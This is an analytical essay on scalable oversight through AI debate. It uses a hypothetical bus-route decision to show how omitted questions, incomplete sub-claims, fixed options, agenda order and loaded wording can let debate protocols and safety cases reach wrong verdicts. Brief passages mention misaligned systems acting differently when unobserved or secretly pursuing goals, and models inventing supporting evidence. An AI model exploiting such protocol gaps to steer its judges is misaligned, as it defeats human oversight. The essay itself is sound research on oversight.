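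The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, though, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in such a field. Safety researchers have similar trouble. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to compare research proposals and estimated their initial agreement at 53%, barely above chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements, and with unsure ratings and close calls excluded, agreement on the remaining 92 pairs reached 77%. The best model picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored close to chance.

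Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Such a model could miss the merit of a proposal that departs from the question for a good reason. But the sample is small, and the low agreement among people makes any gap between models and experts hard to interpret. For the same reason, comparing a model's choices with one expert's wouldn't reliably detect a value error. The night travellers' case depends less on taste, because they would be stranded whether or not experts find their problem interesting.

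The broadest figure on AI-led research comes from Anthropic, which proposed ways to track such research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that people set the high-level goal, supervise and make the final decisions, while Claude does most of the work in between (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude models rated the work, using a sample of about 15,000 tasks according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Since a person can set the goal of work that counts as AI-led, the 26% is not the share of research goals that Claude chose.

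Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more direct about goals. It reports that the model's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, and it lists deciding which problems matter among the things people still do better. It also describes a test in which the company showed models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions and asked for the next step. Another model judged the results. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. The company had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, so the test shows progress between models more than superiority over people. The test also covered only steps within an investigation, so it didn't measure how well models choose what to investigate.

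Even if people keep making the large decisions, they will probably leave more of the small ones to models. Anthropic expects each researcher to direct far more work as models take over the rest of the job. A city official who tells a model to save a certain amount on buses has set the target, but the model may still write all 40 questions and choose ten of them.

### When a missed question can wait

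The evidence partly supports a more relaxed view. People still set most of the important targets, and if they or their models overlook a question, somebody can ask it later. Science often recovers from bad judgement in this way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted despite a lack of evidence. Physicists abandoned it after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

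A delay can also do little harm in the bus case. If the 30 points of harm from cutting route B built up evenly over a year, a city that restored the route after one month would have caused only 2.5 points. The city might reasonably cut the route on a trial basis and wait for complaints.

This relies on somebody noticing the missing question, and nothing will conflict with it the way a new passenger count conflicts with a wrong one. Once route B has closed, the ticket data will show no night passengers on it, which a planner could mistake for a lack of demand. Complaints would be better evidence, unless the city has the same model summarise them and it again treats night travel as a minor matter.

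The safeguard in the safety case sketch has a similar problem. Buhl and colleagues require a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Specifically, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ limits the harm from any single decision and k is the delay before the next round of training. Regular retraining is meant to stop mistakes from accumulating, but it works on the answers and actions that the debates evaluate, and a question nobody asked produces no answer to evaluate. The omission could last through many rounds of training, so k would no longer measure how long the harm continues.

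A question raised later can come too late to prevent the damage. A hospital cleaner who can't get home may lose her job in the first month, and a new bus route in the second month won't necessarily get it back. If the city has sold the night depot in the meantime, restoring the service may cost more than the cut saved. Early omissions can also shape later work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when AI systems design their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the research that optimises for it.

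They consider alignment research an especially bad place to rely on later correction. If an assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Suppose the assessment included no test of whether the system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. The developer could add that test after deployment, but by then the system might already have done the harm the test was meant to prevent.

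## How breaking a task into sub-questions hides a value error

Even if the city debates the right question, whether plan A or plan B is better for its passengers, a value error can enter when somebody breaks "plan A is better" into smaller claims that a judge can check. If those claims leave out something important, they can all be true and the conclusion can still be false.

### Following one branch

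In recursive debate, the debaters split the task themselves. Alice makes a claim and breaks it into sub-claims meant to establish it. Bob picks a sub-claim he thinks is false, Alice breaks that one into smaller sub-claims, and so on until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. The prime-counting game was a recursive debate in which every claim had two parts. If each claim is instead split into three, four levels of splitting produce 81 final sub-claims, and the judge checks only one of them.

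Long arguments usually have many branches, so following only one keeps the debate short. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, this one branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were best. Bob needs to find only one flaw, even if the rest of Alice's case is sound.

This gives Alice a good reason to avoid false sub-claims. Whether she also has a reason to include every relevant sub-claim depends on what Bob is allowed to say in reply. In the 2018 paper's example of a debate about holidays, one debater rules out Bali because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, although nobody had listed passports as a consideration. Debaters who can say anything can bring in new considerations like this. But in the basic recursive game that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation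 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob can only choose among the sub-claims Alice proposed.

### A missing criterion

Suppose savings, daytime passengers kept and night safety matter equally in the choice between the bus plans. The scores below are hypothetical, and higher is better.

| Plan | Savings | Daytime passengers kept | Night safety | Total of all three | Total without night safety |
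|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 12 |

Plan B wins by three points on all three criteria, and plan A wins by three points if night safety is missing.

Alice argues for plan A with two true sub-claims. Plan A scores 8 on savings to plan B's 6, and 7 on daytime passengers to plan B's 6. If Bob challenges the savings scores, Alice splits them into fuel and wages, the judge checks an invoice, and Alice wins. Bob would also lose if he challenged the passenger scores.

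Alice may not have left out night safety to deceive anyone. If w is the weight she gives it, plan A scores 15 + 2w and plan B scores 12 + 8w, so B is ahead only when w is more than one half. A model that gives night travellers one twentieth of their proper weight calculates 15.1 for A and 12.4 for B. At that weight, night safety barely affects the result, and a model keeping its list of sub-claims short will drop the criterion that seems to matter least.

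### What an estimator can do

Prover-estimator debate is a newer form of recursive debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. For example, Alice might claim that a huge number is prime, split the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of her sub-claims is false. A quick test tells both debaters that a factor exists, but finding it could take longer than either has, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't tell which interval to challenge.

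Bob, the estimator, has less to do in the new protocol. Alice, the prover, proposes the sub-claims, and Bob only says how likely each one is to be true. For a yes-or-no claim, the debate runs as follows.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw at Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also proposes sub-claims that should settle the matter.
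3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol randomly draws a set of answers from these probabilities and applies a fixed rule to see what they imply about the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains and he loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, he gains.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim with larger rewards.
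6. At the lowest level, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

In the factoring example with q intervals, Bob can assign each interval a 1/q chance of containing the factor. Alice can't identify an interval where his estimate is far off, so she can't gain much, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she knows the answers and her argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's, whether or not the prover's argument is stable.

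Stability means that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Take any joint distribution over the answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the rule gives a different verdict) ≤ ρ · ε

A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the verdict follows the majority. The verdict changes only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because if each has a one-in-ten chance of being false, there could always be one that is false. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of ρ, which had used conditional probabilities and caused an error in the main theorem.

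Stability also affects how much training the debaters need. If Bob challenged sub-claims at random in an argument with ten sub-claims at each of three levels, he would reach a single hidden flaw about once in a thousand debates. For an argument with a ρ of 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to give a useful signal.

None of this helps Bob with a sub-claim that Alice never proposed. Stability concerns errors in the listed answers, so Alice's two-part argument for plan A can be stable even though it leaves out night safety. Bob can't add a sub-claim, choose which one to pursue or object to the rule.

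The rewards can even lead Bob to agree with her. Suppose the rule is that plan A is better if it beats plan B on both savings and daytime passengers. This rule has a ρ of 2, and with one round of splitting the rewards are weighted ¼ at the start, ½ for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's answer. Bob privately knows that plan B is better.

| Bob's choice | Alice's expected gain and Bob's loss |
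|---|---|
| Says A is better with probability 10%, accepts both sub-claims | ¼ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.475 |
| Says A is better with probability 10%, gives each sub-claim 55% so that both hold together only 10% of the time | ¼ × 0.1 + 1 × 0.45 = 0.475 |
| Says A is better with probability 100%, accepts both sub-claims | ¼ × 1 = 0.25 |

In the first row, he contradicts himself. In the second, he is consistent, but the judge finds Alice's chosen sub-claim true, whichever one she chose. He loses least by agreeing that plan A is better, even though it isn't. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees the right answer under the supplied rule, and plan A does win under that rule.

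The rule can also depend on which sub-claims are on the list, so a designer could make it reject any list that omits night safety. To do that, the designer would first have to recognise that night safety belongs there.

### From the sub-claims to the conclusion

A missing sub-claim is easier to expose in a deductive argument, where the conclusion has to follow from the premises. For example, 1,003 is prime if it has no factor from 2 to 31. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 15 and none from 20 to 31. Both sub-claims are true, but 1,003 is 17 times 59. If the protocol lets Bob attack the step from her sub-claims to her conclusion, he can point out that she skipped 16 to 19. The judge can see that gap without doing any division, and a fixed rule could check for it automatically.

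"Plan A is better on savings and daytime passengers, so plan A is better" also assumes, without saying so, that these are the criteria that matter. Bob can object that night safety is missing. But Alice can reply that it matters too little to change the result, and nothing on the list shows whether she is right. To settle this, the judge needs a view on how much night travellers' safety should count.

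Plan B wins if night safety deserves more than half the weight of each other criterion, and a judge could be confident that it does without knowing whether the right weight is 0.8 or 1.2. Facts also help, such as how many people use the night buses and whether they have another way home.

Bob is defending plan B, so raising the objection would help him if the protocol allows it. But if he is a copy of the model that wrote the list, the objection may not occur to him.

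Safety cases already allow for this kind of objection. In Buhl and colleagues' notation, anyone who breaks a claim into sub-claims has to add a "side-claim" explaining why the sub-claims are adequate, unless they logically imply the claim. A debate protocol could similarly require Alice to include the sub-claim "no other criterion would change the result". Bob could then give that sub-claim a low probability, and Alice would gain by challenging him only if she expected the judge to accept the sub-claim.

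### How well people notice a missing branch

Such a safeguard requires a judge who can tell when a list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in a 1978 study, reprinted as *Fault Trees* (2012), using diagrams that sort the things that can go wrong into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives a later account of the experiments.

The diagram showed why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Their instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

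Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have attributed 46.8% to the catch-all, but they attributed only about twice the original 7.8%. They added the other roughly 31 percentage points to the three branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start.

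Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. But in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, assign them to the remaining branches because the categories are vague, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The main reason was that people failed to think of the missing causes. If that carries over to debate, a judge who never travels at night may accept the claim that "no other criterion would change the result" because they can't think of one.

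The experiments don't show how a judge would respond to an opponent who names the missing branch. The participants had nobody to point it out, and they were estimating how often cars fail rather than how much different harms matter. The results therefore apply better to a debate where Bob can't bring up night safety than to one where he can.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered the same set of problems more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Something similar can happen to the bus plans without any error of judgement. If Alice splits savings into fuel, wages and maintenance, with the same scores for each, and the rule adds up every line, savings counts three times. Plan A then wins by 33 points to 32, even though night safety is still on the list.

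### A tree too large to build

Buhl and colleagues base their safety case for debate on a hypothetical procedure, M, which would generate every possible way of breaking down a claim, follow every sub-claim to the end and ask a judge, or a model of one, about every end point. M would take far too many resources to run, so they have to argue that debate gives almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even when small errors affect them.

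An exhaustive tree includes every argument and counterargument, so it would contain Bob's objection about night safety. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks the original proposal's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. The protocol could fail to match M's answer when that answer depends on such an objection.

M's answers might also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues point out that a false claim can look well supported if a term changes its meaning between sub-claims. Suppose one branch establishes that plan A keeps 98% of passengers, counting only those who travel between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Another establishes that any plan that keeps at least 95% of all passengers strands almost nobody. Both can be true, but together they don't show that plan A strands almost nobody. A judge who sees only the end of one branch may never see both definitions.

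A long debate could cause the same problem even if the judge reads it all. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Alice could define "passengers" near the beginning and use the word differently near the end.

Some protocols use cross-examination, which penalises a debater for giving inconsistent answers in different parts of an argument. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not do this, and they list combining the two as an open problem, which they call "gerrymandering". Cross-examination should help with the shifting definition of passengers. It would help less with a missing criterion, since Alice can leave out night safety everywhere without contradicting herself.

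The judges are another weak point. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones, such as those from a shared bias. A judge model that imitates people can also imitate them badly. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they know the answers, but judges who do well there might do worse elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for stability blank in their sketch, because they did not yet know how to support that part of the case. They consider instability more of a problem for usefulness than for safety, since prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is unstable.

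### Sub-questions that still need judgement

Splitting a task may not remove the need for difficult judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods assume one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly. In their counterexample, a developer asks how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. This question is only part of a larger safety assessment, but experts could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. The equivalent for the bus plan would be "How much weight should the city give to the night survey?"

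Breaking a task into parts can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that holds for safety research. It probably holds for most of the bus plan, where checking a fuel bill is much easier than comparing two complete plans. How much weight to give night safety may be no easier to judge as a separate question, though a judge would at least see that it needs an answer.

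Combining the answers can introduce another error. Suppose three surveys each find little demand for night buses, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If all three rely on ticket machines that don't record cash fares, and the only likely source of error is that most night passengers pay in cash, the chance is still 20%. Treating the surveys as independent would then make the combined conclusion far too confident, even if each survey's stated uncertainty is correct.

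Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong together. This kind of dependence is hard to find because results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Reviewers could reduce the problem by asking an AI system to select a few key papers, but they would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

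In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express some of these links because he assigns probabilities to combinations of sub-claims, so he can say that two would probably fail together. This takes much more computation for long lists. The proof's upper limit on his computation grows in proportion to q · 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. Adding a third criterion to a list of two raises that limit twelvefold, assuming one sub-claim per criterion. The computation he actually uses may be lower, and Alice could put extra criteria at deeper levels instead. Still, the limit gives designers a reason to prefer short lists, which are more likely to leave something out.

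### Splitting without an opponent

Iterated amplification, a related proposal from 2018, breaks tasks down without an opponent. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. A second model can learn to split questions by imitating the person, which saves human time.

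The method doesn't reward anyone for hiding a consideration. If the people who demonstrate how to split the task regularly ask about night travellers, the model that imitates them should learn to include that question. But if they rarely ask, or the model learns to leave the question out, no opponent has an incentive to point out the omission. The combined answers then train the next version of the model, which can learn to prefer plan A without anyone asking it to consider night safety.

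Irving and colleagues note that only the part that answers is needed after training. A city official who asks the finished model which plan is better could therefore get the answer "plan A" with no list of sub-questions to check.

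## How the options and the wording limit what can be argued

Even a judge who weighs every criterion properly has to choose between the two answers the organiser wrote. The wording of the question narrows the choice further, because it determines what counts as an answer.

### An answer nobody listed

Irving and colleagues illustrate free-answer debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers "Alaska". Someone who hears only that answer can't tell whether a better destination exists. Bob then answers "Bali", which sounds warmer and wasn't on any list of options. Alice objects that the passport will be late, Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and they continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

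If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, two opening answers are enough in principle to find the best one. If Alice names a destination that is worse than the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so she has to open with the best. Destinations that neither debater mentions still affect the outcome, because Bob could have mentioned them.

However, debaters must introduce any new option in their opening answers. Irving and colleagues think Alice should lose if she gives up on Alaska halfway through and says "Hawaii", because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. She could also have opened by admitting ignorance, for instance by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank with confidence.

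Assigned sides remove both of these openings. Suppose the city could raise the same money from higher parking fees, with less harm to everyone. Neither advocate in the bus debate can give that answer, and neither would gain by mentioning it. Rules that let a debater add an option would restore Bob's move, though most experiments have used a fixed pair of answers.

### Flaws that both options share

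Fixing the two options can also keep any flaw they share out of the debate. In the earlier figures, cutting A does 60 points of harm and cutting B does 30. Suppose that either cut would lead the city to close the hospital's bus shelter at midnight, and that leaving late-shift staff to wait outside accounts for 20 points of each total. The judge compares 60 with 30 if somebody mentions the shelter and 40 with 10 if nobody does. Cutting B comes out 30 points better either way, so neither advocate has a reason to mention the shelter.

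If the wait did 5 points more harm after cutting A than after cutting B, the advocate of cutting B would gain by describing it, because those 5 points would count towards the verdict. The judge would then learn about the wait, but would still have no answer that avoids it.

A bad option can also look good if the alternative is worse. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much an official can gain from this. The official wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law.

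Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend 50 and dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If rejection would leave spending at 30, she will accept any proposal up to 70. If it would leave spending at 10, she will accept up to 90. She votes for the option she prefers each time, yet the official can get a bigger budget when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, oddly, most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them. Rejecting a proposal then no longer means having no service, so the official has less to threaten them with.

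They suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. The official there could not control the fallback, but an AI that writes a shortlist of two controls both options, which gives it more power. If it offered the city a choice between cutting route A and closing the whole night network, even a perfect judge would cut route A.

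In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often people would choose something other than the two options in a moral dilemma if they could. To each of 307 two-option dilemmas, they added a compromise that kept something from both sides and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a person whom the original options ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the two additions about 60% of the time when humans had written the additions and about 62% when GPT-5 had.

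The 15 language models in the study chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two sets of added options belonged to different dilemmas, so the gap may not be due to who wrote them. People also likely chose the added options more often in the study than they would in a city's decision, because Choi and colleagues designed these options to ease the conflict and a careful official may already have put a compromise on the shortlist. Even so, a correct verdict on the original two options would often have missed the one that people preferred.

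### When the judge may reject both answers

An organiser could allow the judge to return "neither", but this would help only if the judge did so when it should. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions after removing the right answer. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and the scoring gave four points for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer.

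Across 1,118 questions, nine models still picked a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. Not knowing the mathematics doesn't explain all of these errors. On questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right answer was among the options, it picked a wrong one in 8.6% to 45.5% of cases when the right answer was missing.

The warning in the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. Kim and Jung ran six of the models with instructions that described the penalty but didn't warn that every option might be invalid. On questions they could reliably solve, these models chose a wrong option 22% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 46% with the warning. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference. Two models also took a test on other subjects and chose wrong options 40% and 47% of the time, although that test had fewer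 questions and fewer options per question.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports a starker result for models that answer questions about videos. When the right answer was missing and nothing in the prompt suggested that it might be, nearly all the models pointed this out in 0% of cases or close to it. They were also almost as confident as when the right answer was present.

The bus question is harder in one respect, because cutting route B is a workable plan that would save the money, whereas a wrong answer in mathematics contradicts something the model can calculate. To reject the plan, a judge has to know or suspect that a better one exists.

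### The order of several debates

A city with more than two plans can hold a series of debates in which the winner of each one faces the next plan, so 40 plans take 39 debates. If the judge ranks all the plans consistently, the top-ranked plan wins the series no matter when it enters, and the only way to stop it from winning is to leave it out.

Order matters if the judge's preferences run in a circle. Suppose three plans rank as follows.

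| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | A | B | C |
| Daytime passengers kept | B | C | A |
| Night safety | C | A | B |

The judge picks whichever plan is better on at least two of the three criteria. A beats B on savings and night safety, B beats C on savings and daytime passengers, and C beats A on daytime passengers and night safety.

| First debate | Winner | Plan that enters last | Final winner |
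|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The plan that enters last always wins, so whoever writes the schedule picks the outcome, even though every verdict is correct under the judge's rule. This can happen unintentionally. A planner might save the plan it considers most promising for the final debate, and that plan would win because it entered last.

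The city can even end up with a plan that is worse than another on every criterion. For example, a fourth plan, D, might rank directly below A on each one. If the first debate is between A and C, C wins. B then beats C on savings and daytime passengers, and D beats B on savings and night safety. The city ends up with D rather than A, even though all three verdicts were correct.

A circle would also be a problem in the holiday example. Bob could beat whichever of A, B and C Alice named first by naming another, so Alice would have no best answer to learn.

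If each of three criteria ranked three plans at random, a circle like this would occur only one time in 18. Circles can't occur if the judge gives every plan a total score and compares the totals, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. They can occur when the judge counts the criteria each plan wins and ignores the margins, or when the judge's weights shift between debates. The weights may shift if one debate is mostly about savings and the next is mostly about night safety.

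### Agenda control in committees

This problem also arises in majority voting, with voters in place of criteria. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered policies that vary along several dimensions, such as bus spending and parking charges. Either some policy cannot be beaten in a majority vote, or the cycle includes every possible policy, and a suitable series of votes can lead from any policy to any other.

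McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that this requires only weak assumptions about voters' preferences. Each voter's preferences must change smoothly from one policy to the next, and no two voters' preferences may coincide, even over a small range of policies. Someone who controls the agenda can then generally reach virtually any policy, including ones that, like plan D, are worse for everybody than some alternative.

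The theorem shows that such an agenda exists, but not that a realistic one would go so far. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measured how much an agenda can control the outcome using the "yolk", roughly the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favourite policies in half. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to steer the outcome. They found that an agenda can move a group towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. For the bus plan, this suggests that reordering debates among moderate plans could change which of them wins, but that reaching an extreme one would require a long and peculiar schedule.

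Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a chance to try agenda control on a real committee, a flying club they belonged to. The club had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which kinds, and Plott and Levine had their own preferences. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about the remaining options, and the club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

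An agenda for such a meeting might place the question of how many aircraft to buy before or after the question of which types. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) argued that the way an agenda groups the alternatives influences the result systematically enough to be modeled mathematically. They supported this with the club's decision and several series of experiments. In the published version, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was.

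Findings about committees don't fully apply to a single judge, because a committee can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each member ranks the options consistently. A single judge has such circular preferences only if its own comparisons are inconsistent.

### Whether a judge's preferences run in circles

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that many individual economic preferences fail to form a consistent ranking. Later research that allowed for random variation in people's choices found preferences more consistent.

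*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined a common way of ranking AI systems, in which a model judge compares each system's output with that of one fixed baseline. The judge sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, so changing the baseline changed the ranking. These circular preferences came partly from the order in which the outputs appeared and partly from inconsistency in the judge's reasoning.

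Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested moral choices, which are closer to the bus case. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as physically hurting someone or betraying a group. The violations were of seven kinds, and each model judged twelve sets of pairs, one for each order at each of six levels of severity.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the seven violations could be ranked so that the model chose the higher-ranked one in each pair at least half the time. In the other 24, the model's preferences among at least three violations formed a cycle. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to choose the higher-ranked violation with at least 90% probability in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the weaker test and 6 passing the stricter one.

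The rate of circular choices among any particular three violations is probably much lower than 40%, because a set of seven contains 35 groups of three and fails if even one of them is circular. Wasson and colleagues also read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before it could reason. A judge that has read a debate and thought about it might choose more consistently.

When they averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to rank the violations consistently, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. An organiser who checked a judge's consistency only on averages could therefore miss circles in single decisions.

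Leaving a plan out is probably still the greater danger for a short list, because it harms the city just as much even when the judge is completely consistent.

### What a question takes for granted

A question's wording can exclude an option without removing it from the list. "Which cut affects the fewest riders?" presupposes a cut, just as "Which route should be cut?" did. One test for a presupposition is to deny the answer and see what is still assumed. "Cutting route A affects the fewest riders" and "Cutting route A does not affect the fewest riders" both presuppose a cut.

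The question also measures the effect of a cut by headcount. That is harmless if somebody only wants to know how many people ride each bus. But if the city uses the answer to choose a cut, it assumes that headcount is what matters, and both assigned answers rest on that assumption.

Suppose route A carries 20 riders who would suffer an average of 3 points of harm each, because most of them have no other way home. Route B carries 60 riders who would suffer an average of half a point each, because most can walk to another service. The total harm is still 60 points for route A and 30 for route B, but choosing the cut that affects fewer riders would now mean cutting route A, which does more harm.

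| Question | Correct answer | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Which night cut affects the fewest riders? | Cut route A | 40 |
| Which night cut does the least harm? | Cut route B | 70 |
| Which way of saving the money does the least harm? | Run the daytime route less often | 95 |

Measuring harm by the number of riders affected raises the selection loss from 25 points to 55. Adding the daytime plan to the list wouldn't help while the question is worded that way. If 2,000 daytime riders each lose 0.0025 points by waiting slightly longer, the total harm is only 5 points, but the plan still ranks last because it affects far more riders than either night cut.

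The advocate of cutting B has a reason to object to the wording, since it loses if the judge counts the people affected but would win if the judge weighed the harm to them. It could argue that "affects" should mean how badly people suffer. This might work with a judge who has some freedom to interpret the question, but a judge who has to answer it as written should ignore the argument. Neither advocate has a similar reason to argue that no night route should be cut. A debate is therefore more likely to expose a loaded word when the word favours one side.

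### Tests with false premises

A model can raise this kind of objection only if it is willing to question what it has been told. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured this willingness in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests of increasing strength. The mildest asked neutrally whether the claim was true, the middle one presented it as established, and the strongest demanded an article with citations to support it. A separate model then classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or staying neutral, and its classifications matched those of human annotators well on a sample of about 400.

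Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five strengths, and 37% to 70% for the strongest requests. Reasoning slightly improved overall accuracy, by 2 to 11 percentage points in most comparisons with the same model's quicker mode, but it also made the models more decisive, so their mistakes came with fewer reservations.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 43% of these, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always in reply to the two strongest kinds of request.

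An instruction to defend an assigned answer is more like those stronger requests than like a neutral question. Debate usually relies on the opponent to expose invented evidence or a false claim that helps one side. But if the false premise is built into the question, both debaters receive it, and the opponent may need it for its own case. The experiment had no opponents, so it doesn't show how often debaters would leave such a premise unchallenged.

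Newer language models do seem to handle simple false-premise questions. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that they do so easily where earlier models struggled, so it tests premises that a model can recognize as false only by connecting several facts.

All of these tests use premises that somebody can check, as one could check a claim that a night service loses money. A model can't look up whether a city should measure harm by headcount, so the results probably don't carry over directly to choices like that. A model that reliably corrects false facts might still accept a questionable measure.

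### The same moral question in different words

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, reworded moral questions while keeping the choice the same. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. Each dilemma came in four versions, and each model answered every version 30 times, for almost 27,000 answers in total. In the simplest pair of versions, a model had to agree or disagree that "they should" do something, and separately that "they should not". A model that agrees with the first ought to disagree with the second.

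The four smallest models agreed 24% of the time that people should take the proposed action, but disagreed 77% of the time that people should not take it. This gap overstates the inconsistency, because a model can reject a prohibition without recommending the action. People who read a sample of the answers found that counting these rejections as support overstated real support for the action by 38%, though they also found real reversals. Commercial models were mostly steadier. Agreement among all the models fell from 73% to 59% when "should" became "should not".

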